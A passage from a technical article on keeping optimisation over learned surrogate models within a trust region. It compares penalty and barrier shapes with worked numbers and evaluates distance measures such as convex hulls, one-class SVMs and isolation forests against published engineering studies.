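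Another compromise is a penalty that is quadratic for a short distance $\varepsilon$ past the threshold and linear with slope $\lambda$ after that. The search overshoots the threshold by $a\varepsilon/\lambda$ if $\lambda > a$, and never stops if $\lambda < a$. With $\lambda = 10$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, it stops at 3.06. *Huber Loss-Based Penalty Approach to Problems with Linear Constraints* (2023) recommends this kind of penalty because squared penalties are very small near the boundary and because its two parameters set the slope and curvature separately.

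An overshoot of 0.06 hardly matters when the threshold is a rough guess, but at $\lambda = 0.5$ the squared hinge gives an overshoot of 6, which defeats the purpose of having a threshold.

### If the output grows faster than a straight line

Now let the model's output be $r^2$, which has the same slope of 6 at the threshold but keeps getting steeper. The search starts inside the data, slightly away from the mean.

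| Penalty | $\lambda = 0.5$ | $\lambda = 2$ | $\lambda = 10$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | never stops | 0 | 0 |
| Linear hinge | never stops | never stops | 3, if steps are small |
| Squared hinge | never stops | 6 | 3.33 |
| Hinge on squared distance | never stops | 3 | 3 |
| Hard bound | 3 | 3 | 3 |

With the quadratic penalty, the score is now $(1-\lambda)r^2$. The search moves away from the mean without limit if $\lambda < 1$ and returns to the mean if $\lambda > 1$, so no weight makes it stop at $r = 3$.

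The linear hinge fails at every weight, although the failure is easy to miss at $\lambda = 10$. Just past the threshold, the penalty's slope of 10 exceeds the model's slope of 6, so a search that takes small steps stops at $r = 3$. But the model's slope reaches 10 at $r = 5$, and beyond $r = 7$ the score is higher than it was at the threshold. A search that starts past $r = 5$, or jumps there in one large step, never returns to the threshold. An evolutionary algorithm is especially likely to reach this region because it scatters candidates widely.

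The squared hinge and the hinge on squared distance stop the search for any $\lambda$ above 1. They would fail in the same way as the linear hinge if the output grew as $r^3$. ReLU networks eventually become linear, so either squared penalty will always stop a search on a ReLU network. The risk is greater with fitted polynomials, or when a network predicts the logarithm of a quantity and the search maximises the quantity itself. In the latter case, the quantity grows exponentially, faster than every penalty in the table. Maximising the predicted logarithm instead ranks inputs in the same order and avoids the problem.

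### Penalties that level off

Some penalties level off far from the data. One example is subtracting $\lambda(1 - e^{-r^2/2})$ from the score, which penalises low probability density directly. The density can't fall below zero, so this penalty never exceeds $\lambda$, and going $\lambda/a$ further out is enough to offset it. With $a = 6$ and a maximum penalty of 10, any input more than 1.7 standard deviations past the threshold scores better than one at the threshold. Penalising the negative logarithm of the density avoids this, because for normally distributed data that penalty grows as $r^2/2$.

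A step penalty has a similar weakness. Ruiz-Gonzalez, Arlt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural surrogates for designing gravitational wave detectors*, search a network for sensitive detector designs that don't overload any optical component. For each component they add

$$\big(\alpha + \beta(x - x_{\text{th}})\big)\,\sigma\big(\gamma(x - x_{\text{th}})\big)$$

where $x$ is the logarithm of the predicted light power, $x_{\text{th}}$ is the component's limit and $\sigma$ is a smooth step from 0 to 1. With their values of $\alpha = 10$, $\beta = 1$ and $\gamma = 1000$, the penalty jumps by 10 within about a hundredth of a unit and then rises with slope 1.

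They use this term on outputs, and keep inputs in range by restricting the values the search can choose. It would make a poor distance penalty on its own. In the running example, a search with small steps would stop just inside the threshold, at 2.99. But a search that lands just past the jump would keep moving outward, because the model's slope there is 6 and the penalty's is only 1. Beyond $r = 5$, it would have gained back more than the 10 it lost at the jump. A larger $\beta$ would fix this.

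### Barriers

A barrier works from the inside. It subtracts $-\mu\ln(k-r)$, which rises without limit as $r$ approaches $k$. The slope is $\mu/(k-r)$, so in the example the search stops at

$$r = k - \frac{\mu}{a}$$

This is 2.92 for $\mu = 0.5$, 2.67 for $\mu = 2$ and 1.33 for $\mu = 10$. Here a smaller weight brings the search closer to the threshold. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) describes penalties and barriers as approaching the limit from opposite sides, since penalties allow violations and barriers never do.

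A logarithmic barrier keeps the search inside the trust region for any model whose output is finite there, however fast the output grows further out. Because the logarithm is undefined outside the region, the search must start inside it, and the optimiser must shorten any step that would cross the boundary. In 100 dimensions, a typical training input is a valid starting point only if the threshold lies outside the shell of data.

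*L3Ms* (2024) uses a relaxed barrier that is defined everywhere. It follows the logarithm until $r$ is within $s$ of the threshold, then continues in a straight line with slope $\mu/s$. Setting $s = \mu^2$ makes that slope $1/\mu$, so the function approaches a hard wall as $\mu$ shrinks. Past the join it behaves like a linear hinge, so its slope must likewise exceed $a$ to stop the search. At $\mu = 0.1$ the final slope is 10 and the search stops at 2.98. At $\mu = 0.5$ the final slope is 2 and the search never stops.

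### Separate coordinates or one joint distance

With several coordinates, the penalty can apply to each violation, to the worst violation only, or to the joint distance. If a model rises by 3 per standard deviation in each of four whitened coordinates, its steepest slope is $\sqrt{4 \times 9} = 6$, as before, in the direction that moves all four equally.

Under a sum of linear hinges, moving one coordinate past the threshold raises the prediction by 3 per unit and the penalty by $\lambda$ per unit. Any $\lambda$ above 3 therefore stops every coordinate at the threshold. The search ends at the corner of the box, where all four coordinates equal 3, the joint distance is 6 and the prediction is 36 above average.

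Penalising only the largest coordinate stops the search at the same corner, but requires a much higher weight. Moving all four coordinates outward together raises the prediction by 12 per standard deviation and incurs only one penalty, so $\lambda$ must exceed 12. A linear hinge on the joint distance requires a weight above 6 and stops the search at a distance of 3, where each coordinate is at 1.5 and the prediction is 18 above average.

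For $d$ coordinates with equal slopes, the minimum weights are $a/\sqrt{d}$ for the sum, $a\sqrt{d}$ for the maximum and $a$ for the joint distance. In 100 dimensions with $a = 6$, these are 0.6, 60 and 6, so a weight tuned for one form generally won't suit another. It is also an easy mistake in code to average the violations over coordinates instead of summing them. This divides the weight by $d$, so in 100 dimensions a nominal weight of 10 acts like 0.1.

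Penalising the maximum also slows the search. Liang, Liang and colleagues (2022), in *Optimization for Robustness Evaluation beyond $\ell_p$ Metrics*, ran adversarial searches on images under a limit on the largest change to any pixel. The gradient of that limit is zero for every pixel except the one with the largest change, so correcting all the pixels takes many steps. They replaced the single limit with one for each pixel and combined the violations by taking the square root of the sum of their squares. On a test image, this version converged much faster than the original, which did not finish within 600 seconds.

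### Choosing the weight

The weight has units of output per standard deviation for a linear hinge, and output per squared standard deviation for a squared penalty. If the model's output changes from kilograms to grams, $a$ grows a thousandfold and $\lambda$ must grow by the same factor. A sensible first step is to divide the output by its standard deviation over the training data, which makes $a$ exactly 1 for a model that is linear in the whitened coordinates. Real models are steeper in some places, so it is worth measuring the gradient at a sample of training inputs and along a trial search.

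For the squared hinge, one trial run is nearly enough to choose the weight $\lambda$. The overshoot is inversely proportional to $\lambda$, so if a weight of 2 gives an overshoot of 1.5 and the user can accept 0.1, the next weight to try is 30. The user can't choose $\lambda$ by comparing predicted outputs, because $\lambda = 0$ always gives the highest prediction. The user has to compare distances or evaluate the true function instead.

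Some published penalties have no weight at all. Ren, Padilla and Malof (2020), in *Benchmarking Deep Inverse Models over time, and the Neural-Adjoint method*, search a network for an input whose predicted output matches a target $y$. They add a "boundary loss", a linear hinge on each coordinate that begins at the edge of the training range:

$$\max\!\left(0,\; |x - \mu| - \tfrac{1}{2}R\right)$$

Here $R$ is the width of the range, or of the central 95% of the distribution if it has no limits. *Inverse deep learning methods and benchmarks for artificial electromagnetic material design* (2021) gives the same loss, also without a weight.

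This works because the main objective is the squared error $(\hat f(x) - y)^2$, whose slope falls to zero as the prediction approaches the target $y$. If any input inside the range matches the target, its total loss is zero, while every input outside has a positive loss whatever the weight. An extremal search has no target at which its slope falls to zero, so the same unweighted hinge fails whenever $a$ is greater than 1. *Fast Design Space Exploration of Nonlinear Systems* (Narain, Mak and colleagues, 2021) has the same problem in its textbook example, which adds $\max(0, x-1)$ to an objective to enforce $x \le 1$.

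Adversarial searches can also benefit from a target. Liang and colleagues found that the model's error could grow until it outweighed the distance limit. Since any positive margin counts as a successful attack, they capped the objective at a margin of 0.01, so the search gains nothing by going further. An engineer who knows how good a design needs to be can cap an extremal search in the same way.

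The observed size of violations can also guide the choice of penalty. *DisCO* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) uses a squared hinge to limit how far a language model moves from its previous version during training. Li, Lin and colleagues chose both the threshold and the weight after measuring typical movements.

### Steep penalties and gradient steps

A larger weight $\lambda$ always brings the stopping point of the squared hinge closer to the threshold, but it also requires smaller gradient ascent steps. With step size $\eta$, each step near the stopping point multiplies the remaining error by $1 - 2\lambda\eta$. The error shrinks only if $\eta$ is below $1/\lambda$, which is one millionth when $\lambda$ is a million.

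In the example with $\lambda = 10$, the step size must be below 0.1. Suppose it is 0.15 and the search has reached 3.4, close to the correct stopping point of 3.3. The search then moves to 3.1, 3.7, 2.5 and back to 3.4. It repeats this cycle until time runs out and returns whichever point it is on. A plain quadratic penalty is worse because it has no flat interior to stop the errors from growing, so they double at every step.

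With a linear hinge and a fixed step size, the search never settles. At $\lambda = 10$ and $\eta = 0.1$, it moves 0.6 outward from any point inside the threshold and 0.4 inward from any point outside. Shrinking the steps over time fixes this, as does keeping the best permitted point found so far. Kinks cause more trouble for optimisers that estimate curvature, so *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Solving Inverse Problems with Neural Networks* (2024) rewrote Ren and colleagues' boundary loss in a differentiable form.

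When inputs have many coordinates, a steep penalty also slows the search along the boundary, where better inputs may remain. The penalty rises sharply in the outward direction but is flat along the boundary, so steps small enough for the outward direction make very slow progress along the boundary.

For a Mahalanobis distance, a hard bound is easy to impose and avoids much of this trouble. After each step, if the whitened vector $u$ is longer than $k$, the search replaces it with $k\,u/\lVert u \rVert$. This projects the input onto the trust region and needs no weight. One drawback is that optimisers with momentum don't account for the change the projection makes to the input. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* adds that for complicated limits the projection can be as hard as the original problem. Penalties are most useful for such limits.

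### Raising the weight in stages

The classical way to use a squared penalty is to solve the problem with a small weight, then repeatedly increase the weight and solve again from the previous answer. In the example, the search stops at 9, 4.5, 3.3 and 3.03 for weights of 0.5, 2, 10 and 100. *Penalty methods to compute stationary solutions* states that if each stage finds its global optimum and the weight grows without limit, any point the answers converge to solves the constrained problem. Because the weight at which a hinge penalty becomes exact is unknown in practice, *Parallel Optimization* (2026) follows a similar schedule with a smoothed hinge.

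This schedule is risky on a learned model because the classical method assumes that the objective is valid outside the limit, which is not true here. The first stage ends nine standard deviations from the mean, and if the model has a false peak there, later stages may never leave it. Starting inside the data with a substantial weight is safer. *Sampling-Based Batch Sequential Design by Stein Variational Gradient Descent* (2026) does this when choosing experiments within limits. It places all its points inside the permitted box and then applies a large weight to the squared distance from the box.

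An augmented Lagrangian method reaches the threshold without an enormous weight, by shifting where the penalty begins. It uses

$$\lambda\,\max\!\left(0,\; r - k + \frac{m}{2\lambda}\right)^2$$

where $m$, the multiplier, starts at zero. After each run it changes $m$ to $m + 2\lambda(r-k)$, or to zero if that is negative, and searches again.

With $\lambda = 2$, the first run uses an ordinary squared hinge penalty and stops at 4.5. The update sets the multiplier $m$ to 6, so the penalty begins at 1.5 instead of 3. The second run again goes 1.5 past the point where the penalty begins, and stops at 3. *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) notes that the multiplier relieves the poor conditioning that large weights cause.

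Convergence is less reliable when the output curves upward. For the output $r^2$ with $\lambda = 2$, successive runs alternate between 6 and 0 indefinitely, but with $\lambda = 10$ they stop at 3.33, 2.96 and 3.00. *CSPO* (2026) warns of the same oscillation in reinforcement learning, where the weight often needs careful tuning for each task. The method therefore reduces the tuning but does not eliminate it.

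### The quadratic penalty as a Gaussian prior

The quadratic penalty has a natural reading in terms of probability. Maximising $\hat f(x) - \lambda r^2$ gives the same answer as maximising

$$e^{\hat f(x)} \times e^{-\lambda r^2}$$

The second factor is, up to a constant, a normal distribution with variance $1/(2\lambda)$ in each whitened coordinate. It acts as a prior, describing which inputs are plausible before the prediction is considered. At $\lambda = 0.5$ the prior is the normal distribution fitted to the training data. At $\lambda = 10$ its standard deviation is 0.22, so most of the training data is implausible under it.

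When the search is for an input that explains a measurement, this reading fixes the weight. Suppose the measured output $y$ equals the true output plus normal noise of standard deviation $s$. The most probable input then minimises

$$\big(\hat f(x) - y\big)^2 + s^2 r^2$$

so the correct weight is the variance of the noise. An extremal search has no measurement and no noise level. Its weight just sets the exchange rate between a better prediction and a more ordinary input.

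The other shapes correspond to other priors. A hard bound gives equal probability to everything inside the threshold and none to anything outside. The hinges are also flat inside the threshold, but outside it the probability falls exponentially for the linear hinge and like the tail of a normal curve for the squared hinge. Ren and colleagues compare their boundary loss to a prior that is uniform over the training range. They point out that it assumes the model is equally accurate everywhere within that range and gets worse at the same rate in every direction outside it.

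Interpreting the penalty as a Gaussian prior is most accurate when the vectors being searched were designed to be normally distributed. Khaireh-Walieh and colleagues suggest training a generator that turns normally distributed vectors into designs, then searching over those vectors while penalising large values or keeping each value within two standard deviations. Even then, the search looks for the most probable vector, which in high dimensions can lie much closer to the origin than typical samples do. With a linear model of slope 6 in 100 dimensions and $\lambda = 0.5$, the search stops at a distance of 6 from the origin, while random samples from the distribution it maximises (the prior times the exponentiated prediction) lie at about 11.7.

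### When a penalty and a constraint give the same answer

If the prediction is a concave function of the input (it curves downward or is straight) and the distance is convex, every distance limit has a matching penalty weight. The input that maximises the prediction within the limit also maximises the prediction minus this weight times the distance. The weight is the Lagrange multiplier, the rate at which the best achievable prediction improves as the limit loosens. In the running example it is 6.

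Even knowing the multiplier is not always enough to fix where the search stops. With a penalty of $6r$ and no threshold, the score is $6r - 6r = 0$ everywhere, so every distance is optimal, including 3. With the quadratic penalty and $\lambda = 1$, only a distance of 3 is optimal.

Neural networks are rarely concave. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, give a small problem where no penalty weight gives the correct answer: minimise $\cos x$ for $x$ between 0 and $\pi/2$, subject to $\sin x \le \varepsilon$. The correct answer is $x = \arcsin\varepsilon$. If the search minimises $\cos x + c\sin x$, it ends at $\pi/2$ for every $c$ below 1, which violates the constraint, and at 0 for every $c$ above 1, which gives up all the available improvement. The quadratic distance penalty failed in the same way when the output grew as $r^2$.

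A hinge penalty works in this example. Minimising $\cos x + c\max(0, \sin x - \varepsilon)$ gives $\arcsin\varepsilon$ for every $c$ above $\sqrt{(1+\varepsilon)/(1-\varepsilon)}$, which is 1.73 when $\varepsilon = 0.5$. Ramirez and colleagues exempt penalties of this type from their criticism because such penalties apply only when the limit is exceeded, and so keep the limit in the formula.

They also argue against fixed weights because tuning them is laborious. In one experiment on training a classifier, they required an average predicted probability of at least 70% for one class. None of 20 penalty weights spanning six orders of magnitude landed within a percentage point of the target. A method that adjusted the weight during training landed that close for 15 of 20 step sizes. They concede that a finer grid might have contained a suitable weight. Tuning is also less of a burden for input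 searches, because trying another weight on a frozen surrogate takes seconds or minutes. In their setting, it means training the network again.

Their other argument applies better here. A limit of three standard deviations is a claim that someone else can check, and relaxing it to four is a visible decision. In the running example, lowering $\lambda$ from 2 to 1 moves the squared hinge's stopping point from 4.5 to 6, the same proportional increase, but looks like routine tuning. Reporting the final input's distance from the training data alongside its prediction makes the change visible.

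### Published comparisons

No published study appears to have compared a quadratic penalty, a linear hinge, a squared hinge and a hard bound on the same extremal search. The stopping points above follow from the algebra, but no one has measured how much the penalty's shape matters on real surrogates.

Ren and colleagues compared their linear hinge with no penalty. When the task was to find a throw that lands a projectile at a given distance, the penalty reduced the mean squared error of the best of 200 solutions from 4.78 to 0.0000035. On a robotic arm task, it reduced the error only from 0.0000015 to 0.0000009. The benefit evidently depends on how often the unpenalised search leaves the data and finds a false match there.

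The closest thing to a comparison of penalty shapes comes from adversarial search. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) looks for the smallest change to an image that makes a classifier choose a particular wrong class. Distance is therefore the objective, and the penalty is for failing to fool the classifier, which reverses their usual roles. The study tried seven penalties on 1,000 handwritten digits, using 20 rounds of binary search to choose the weight for each.

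Smoothing the hinge penalty made almost no difference, but the quantity it was applied to mattered a lot. When the penalty was computed from the network's raw class scores, the search always succeeded, with an average change to the input of 3.47 for the hinge and 3.53 for its smooth version, softplus. When the penalty was computed from the final probabilities, the search succeeded only 44% of the time with either shape.

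According to the paper, probabilities barely respond to small changes near the original image but respond strongly near the decision boundary. A weight large enough to get the search moving is therefore far too large later, and the search heads for the wrong class regardless of distance. A fixed weight works only if the slopes of the probability term and the distance penalty stay roughly in proportion along the whole path. The same condition applies to an extremal search on a model whose output is flat inside the data and steep outside it.

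Liang and colleagues compared whole methods on one task, fooling an image classifier within a limit on perceptual distance. With the cross-entropy objective, their constrained solver succeeded on 94% of images, a penalty method on 81% and a projection method on 26%. A faster variant of the penalty method succeeded on 4%, and 74% of its final images broke the distance limit. The two penalty methods differed by 77 percentage points, more than the better one differed from either the solver or the projection method.

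## Which measure of distance works best in design problems?

The Mahalanobis distance treats the training data as a single ellipsoid, but design data can have bends, holes and separate clusters. Engineers have therefore tried other measures. When Shi and colleagues compared six measures, isolation forests led to the best designs and the Mahalanobis distance came fourth. However, their test problems favoured any method that stayed close to the average training input, so the ranking may not hold for real designs.

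Most published tests use these measures as hard limits. Each measure can also replace $d(x)$ in a distance penalty, although some work badly with gradient steps.

### Convex hulls and support vector machines

The convex hull of the training inputs $x_1, \dots, x_N$ contains every point of the form

$$x = \sum_{j} w_j x_j, \qquad w_j \ge 0, \qquad \sum_j w_j = 1$$

The hull has no threshold to tune, and its limits are linear, which suits most solvers. In the engine example, Yang and colleagues noted that the hull also made the problem closer to convex, because it confined the search to a small part of the allowed settings.

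The hull can be too large because it includes the straight line between any two training inputs, so it fills holes, bridges the gaps between clusters and covers the inside of a bend. A single outlier also stretches it. In some problems the hull is too small instead. *Optimization with Dynamic Constraint Learning (DCL)* (2026) points out that when a problem's constraints come from learned models, the trust region may contain no input that satisfies them. A hard limit then leaves the search with no answer, while a penalty would let it go outside the region.

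A one-class support vector machine (SVM) can follow more complicated shapes. It admits an input if

$$\sum_{j} \alpha_j\, e^{-\gamma \lVert x - x_j \rVert^2} \ge \rho$$

Each term is a bump centred on a training input, and the trust region is wherever the bumps add up to at least $\rho$. Training determines $\rho$ and the heights $\alpha_j$, many of which are zero. The user chooses $\gamma$, which controls the width of the bumps, and a cap on the share of training inputs that may fall outside the region. This cap lets the SVM ignore outliers.

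Schweidtmann, Weber and colleagues (2020), in *Obey validity limits of data-driven models*, compared the hull and the SVM on eight sets of two-dimensional inputs. For each set, they trained a network to copy a known function and then searched for the network's lowest prediction inside each trust region. The table gives the difference between the network's prediction and the true function's value at the input the search found.

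| Shape of the data | Error with convex hull | Error with SVM |
|---|---|---|
| Banana | 8.52 | 0.11 |
| Two circles | 3.65 | 0.01 |
| Box | 2.14 | 0.07 |
| Box with a hole | 1.65 | 0.70 |
| Circle with a hole | 0.41 | 0.02 |
| Two ovals | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Oval | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| Second box | 0.05 | 0.05 |

On the banana-shaped data, the search inside the hull ended at the hull's edge, away from the data. The network predicted −5.2 there, but the true value was about 3.3. The first box has no hole or bend, yet noisy points stretched its hull enough to cause an error of 2.14.

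Schweidtmann and colleagues recommend checking the data for holes and clusters, then using the SVM if there are any and the hull otherwise. Their check, persistent homology, draws a disc around each data point, enlarges the discs, and records which gaps last longest as the discs merge. It works in many dimensions, where the data can't be inspected on a plot. But it does not detect bends or outliers, and Schweidtmann and colleagues acknowledge that the banana gave much the same result as the ordinary boxes and oval. Their rule would therefore choose the hull for the banana and the first box, two of the three data sets on which the hull did worst.

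The SVM depends heavily on $\gamma$, which sets the width of its bumps. If the bumps are too narrow, the trust region breaks up into islands around individual training inputs, and if they are too wide, the region covers the holes again. There are usually no examples of bad inputs to tune $\gamma$ against. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) tested several measures on regions of known shape, with an automatic rule choosing the SVM's settings. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the SVM scored 0.997 on two separate blobs but only 0.34 on a banana-shaped region, about the same as the hull's 0.33.

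The SVM also makes a poor penalty because all the bumps fade to zero far from the data, so the shortfall below $\rho$ levels off.

### Distance from a principal-component subspace

When inputs are correlated, a few directions often account for most of their variation. Principal component analysis finds these directions. Mistry, Letsios and colleagues (2018), in *Mixed-Integer Convex Nonlinear Optimization with Gradient-Boosted Trees Embedded*, penalise departures from the subspace that the leading directions span:

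$$\lambda\,\lVert (I - P)\,z \rVert^2$$

Here $z$ is the vector of z-scores and $P$ projects it onto the subspace, so $(I-P)z$ is the part that sticks out.

This penalty does not restrict movement within the subspace. In the earlier example of two variables with a correlation of 0.9, the leading direction is the one in which both variables rise together. The point (2, −2) gets a penalty of $8\lambda$, while (20, 20) gets none, although its Mahalanobis distance is 20.5. Only the separate limits on each variable keep the search from going further in that direction.

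A penalty on distance from a subspace can also miss gaps between clusters. Mistry and colleagues give an example with three variables, where the second and third are both 0 in half of the data and both 1 in the other half. The point (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) lies in the gap between the halves but gets no penalty because it is in the subspace. They suggest running a separate search for each cluster, with a penalty fitted only to that cluster.

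The distance penalty was tested on a catalyst design problem from the chemical company BASF. The learned model was a sum of 8,800 decision trees with 42 input variables, 37 of which were proportions of chemicals. A second penalty pushed these proportions to add up to 100%. The subspace had two dimensions, so the distance penalty acted on the other 40. The search minimised the model's prediction plus both penalties, so lower scores are better.

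The table shows the best scores that Gurobi, a commercial solver, found in an hour and in a day. The last column gives the tightest lower bound on the score that either Gurobi or the researchers' algorithm proved.

| $\lambda$ | Best score after 1 hour | Best score after 24 hours | Proven limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −101.6 | −154.8 | −366.0 |
| 10 | −100.1 | −118.8 | −336.8 |
| 100 | 11.5 | −94.2 | −187.0 |
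| 1,000 | 606.5 | −85.9 | −86.0 |

As $\lambda$ rose from 1 to 1,000, the best score after a day worsened from −154.8 to −85.9. The direction of this change follows from algebra, because raising $\lambda$ cannot improve any input's score and therefore cannot improve the best possible score.

The size of the change is harder to interpret, because the best possible score at $\lambda = 1$ is known only to lie between −366.0 and −154.8. The heavier penalty could therefore worsen the best possible score by much more than the table suggests. Computing time mattered almost as much as the penalty weight. At $\lambda = 1$, the extra 23 hours improved the score by 53, while going from the lightest to the heaviest penalty worsened it by 69.

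These scores also combine the prediction with the penalties, so they don't show how much predicted performance the search gave up. More importantly, Mistry and colleagues did not test any of the recommended catalysts. Their results show that a heavier penalty restricts the search, but not that it makes the predictions more accurate or the catalysts better. Testing that would require making the catalyst recommended at each weight and measuring its performance.

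### Isolation forests and nearest neighbours

An isolation forest is a set of decision trees that cut up the input space at random. Each cut asks whether one variable lies above or below a random value, and a tree keeps cutting until it has separated the data points from one another or reached a depth limit. An unusual input typically ends up alone after only a few cuts. The standard method averages the number of cuts over all the trees. As *An Extended Validity Domain for Constraint Learning* (2024) describes, Shi and colleagues instead require it to exceed a threshold $k$ in every tree:

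$$\min_t\, \delta_t(x) > k$$

where $\delta_t(x)$ is the number of cuts on the path to $x$ in tree $t$.

This rule is strict because any one tree can exclude an input. If 100 trees each admitted 99% of the data and excluded points independently, only 37% of the data would pass all of them. Real trees overlap in what they exclude, so the loss would be smaller, but adding trees can only shrink the region.

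Isolation forests can represent bends and separate clusters. In *Defining Operational Conditions*, the isolation forest scored 0.82 on the banana-shaped region on which the SVM failed. On a five-dimensional region with constraints, however, it scored 0.68 and the SVM 0.87. Each cut uses only one variable, so a tree needs many cuts to follow a slanted boundary. The number of cuts also changes only in jumps, so it has no useful gradient for a search.

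A nearest-neighbour limit uses the average distance to the $K$ closest training inputs:

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} \lVert x - x_{(i)} \rVert \le k$$

where $x_{(i)}$ is the $i$-th closest. The trust region follows the data around bends and holes without any assumption about their shape. With $K = 1$, though, a single faulty record creates its own small trusted area. A larger $K$ reduces this risk. *Physics-Structured Surrogate Modeling and Conformal Robust Multipoint Optimization for Glider Wing Design* (2025) uses the 20 nearest designs, with a threshold that it fixes in advance from calibration data. It combines this limit with a separate estimate of the model's error, and then uses a 60-run external test to check whether the two together were cautious enough.

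A single threshold on distance to the nearest training input can be too tight where data are sparse and too loose where they are dense. In high dimensions, a threshold loose enough to admit typical new data can also admit the mean, even though no training data lie near it. For example, with 1,000 training inputs and 100 independent standard normal coordinates, a new input from the same distribution typically lies about 11 from its nearest neighbour, while the mean lies only about 8 from the nearest training input.

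### Six measures on seven test functions

Shi and colleagues compared these measures on seven standard test functions with between two and ten inputs. For each function, they generated ten data sets of 1,000 points and fitted a linear regression, a random forest and a neural network to each, which gave 210 search problems. They added noise with the same variance as the function's output, so even a perfect model would have had a test $R^2$ of about 0.5. The neural networks and random forests mostly had test $R^2$ values between 0.3 and 0.45, and the linear regressions were close to zero.

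An optimiser then searched for the input with the lowest prediction, first with only a limit on each variable and then with each trust region added. Shi and colleagues evaluated the true function at every solution. In the table, "gap closed" is the share of the gap between the original solution's true value and the true minimum that the trust region closed. The SVM appears twice because they solved it once with an exact solver and once with a faster heuristic.

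| Trust region | Gap closed | Reduction in prediction error | Worse than no trust region (of 210) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation forest | 73.0% | 81.6% | 15 |
| SVM, heuristic | 64.3% | 75.1% | 26 |
| SVM, exact solver | 62.1% | 75.2% | 38 |
| Nearest neighbours | 58.2% | 62.5% | 30 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 46.2% | 52.4% | 36 |
| Convex hull | 43.9% | 49.9% | 36 |
| Principal components | 21.3% | 23.3% | 74 |

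The isolation forest gave the best true value in 13 of the 21 combinations of function and model. Every measure improved results on average, but each also made some worse.

The isolation forest was also fast. On a four-input function, most searches took under two seconds with every measure except the SVM. With the exact solver and a linear regression, all ten SVM searches used nearly the full hour allowed, and only two reached a proven optimum. On some of the larger problems, the SVM searches found no permitted input within the hour. Part of this slowness comes from how the solver handles the problem. Schweidtmann and colleagues solved each of their SVM searches in under a second with a formulation that branches only on the design variables, although their problems had only two such variables.

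Another baseline is to reuse the training design with the best recorded output, which needs no model. With a neural network, the isolation forest led to a design with a better true value than this baseline on five of the seven functions. The Mahalanobis limit did so on only one and did worse than the baseline on the other six.

### Why did isolation forests win?

Shi and colleagues did not test why isolation forests did best, and their ranking reflects the settings they chose as well as the measures themselves. One likely reason is that the forests' trust region was stricter. Its threshold was about half the average depth of the training points, while the Mahalanobis limit admitted 95% of the distribution and the hull admitted every training input. The principal-component limit restricted only one direction, leaving seven free on an eight-input function. The nearest-neighbour measure used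 only the tenth of the training inputs with the best outputs, which itself steers the search towards good designs.

A strict distance penalty helped because the training data were centred on the true minimum. Returning the average training input, without using the model, would have given almost exactly the minimum of every function.

On the four-input Powell function, the linear regression had an average test $R^2$ of −0.02, so it predicted no better than a constant. Yet the isolation forest lowered the average true value of the solution from 30,014 to 197, and the Mahalanobis limit lowered it to 4,579. Since the model could not usefully guide the search, almost all of this gain must have come from staying near the centre.

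The isolation forest also gave the best true value in 14 of 21 combinations when Shi and colleagues removed the training inputs closest to the minimum. However, the minimum was still at the centre of the data. A fairer test would place the minimum off-centre, where a very strict region could exclude it, and set every threshold to admit the same share of held-out data.

### A classifier that compares designs with the training data

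The measures above describe the training data without regard to where the search goes. Damani, Brookes and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond the training set*, instead train a classifier to distinguish the training inputs from the designs that a search has produced. If the classifier sees equal numbers of each and gives an input a probability $\rho(x)$ of being a design, then ideally

$$\frac{\rho(x)}{1-\rho(x)} = \frac{p_{\text{design}}(x)}{p_{\text{train}}(x)}$$

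where $p_{\text{design}}$ and $p_{\text{train}}$ are the densities of the two groups. A probability of 0.9 means that such inputs are nine times as common among the designs as in the training data. This ratio is much easier to estimate in many dimensions than the training density itself.

They tested it on adeno-associated viruses, which gene therapies use to carry genetic material into cells. One model predicted how well a virus variant would enter cells, and another predicted whether it would assemble and package its genetic material. A genetic algorithm ran for 15 rounds from each of nine starting sequences to improve predicted entry into cells, and every sequence had to pass the packaging model. The researchers then made and measured about 5,000 sequences from all stages of the search.

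In the later rounds, most of the sequences failed to package, although the model had rated all of them acceptable. The error in predicted entry also rose sharply, though the model had been accurate on held-out data. The classifier's score rose steadily along with these failures, but the usual alternative, disagreement between several separately trained models, did not track them well.

Damani and colleagues then asked what would have happened if they could have tested only 100 sequences. They discarded those with high classifier scores and chose the 100 with the best predictions from the rest. This generally found better sequences than filtering by model disagreement, and at some cutoffs the 100 included the best sequence in the whole experiment. Loosening the cutoff too far gave worse results, because it let in more sequences that failed despite high predictions.

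This is stronger evidence than a test on synthetic functions, but it comes from filtering designs after the search finished. If the classifier were used as a penalty during the search, the search could exploit the classifier's errors as well as the surrogate's. The designs would also shift away from those the classifier had learned to recognise, so the classifier would need retraining. Another drawback is that the ratio is high wherever the search concentrates, even if the surrogate is accurate there. Damani and colleagues argue that differences in the training density usually matter more.

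### Staying near a layout that already works

Wang, Tan Jerome and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Sensor Placement for Hydrogen Leak Detection in Enclosed Infrastructure*, measure distance from a known design instead of from the data as a whole. They had to place 15 hydrogen sensors on the ceiling of a 50 by 30 metre garage. They gave each layout a score, with a maximum of 1, that combined the share of leaks detected, the speed of detection and the coverage of the floor, minus penalties for impractical layouts. They then trained a neural network to predict this score, using 800 layouts they had evaluated against 180 simulated leaks.

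Without a distance penalty, the search found layouts that the network overestimated, and the gap between surrogate and simulator was −0.11. This is a large error for this problem. An evenly spaced grid scored 0.782 in the simulator and the best layout from a genetic algorithm scored 0.826, a difference of only 0.044. Wang and colleagues then subtracted a hinge penalty on the squared distance from the starting layout $x_0$:

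$$\lambda\,\max\!\left(0,\; \lVert x - x_0 \rVert^2 - r^2\right)$$

with $r = 5$ metres and $\lambda = 0.5$. The gap fell to +0.017.

The main text gives $\lambda$ as 0.05 and the supplement gives 0.5, but the difference probably doesn't matter. At the 5-metre threshold, the penalty's slope is 0.5 per metre with the smaller weight and 5 with the larger. The search passes the threshold only if its objective rises faster than that, and even a rise of 0.5 per metre would cover half of the score's main range in a single metre. It is less clear what the 5 metres refers to. The formula appears to combine the movements of all 15 sensors, in which case each could move only 1.3 metres if they all moved equally. But according to the description of the method, each sensor can move 5 metres.

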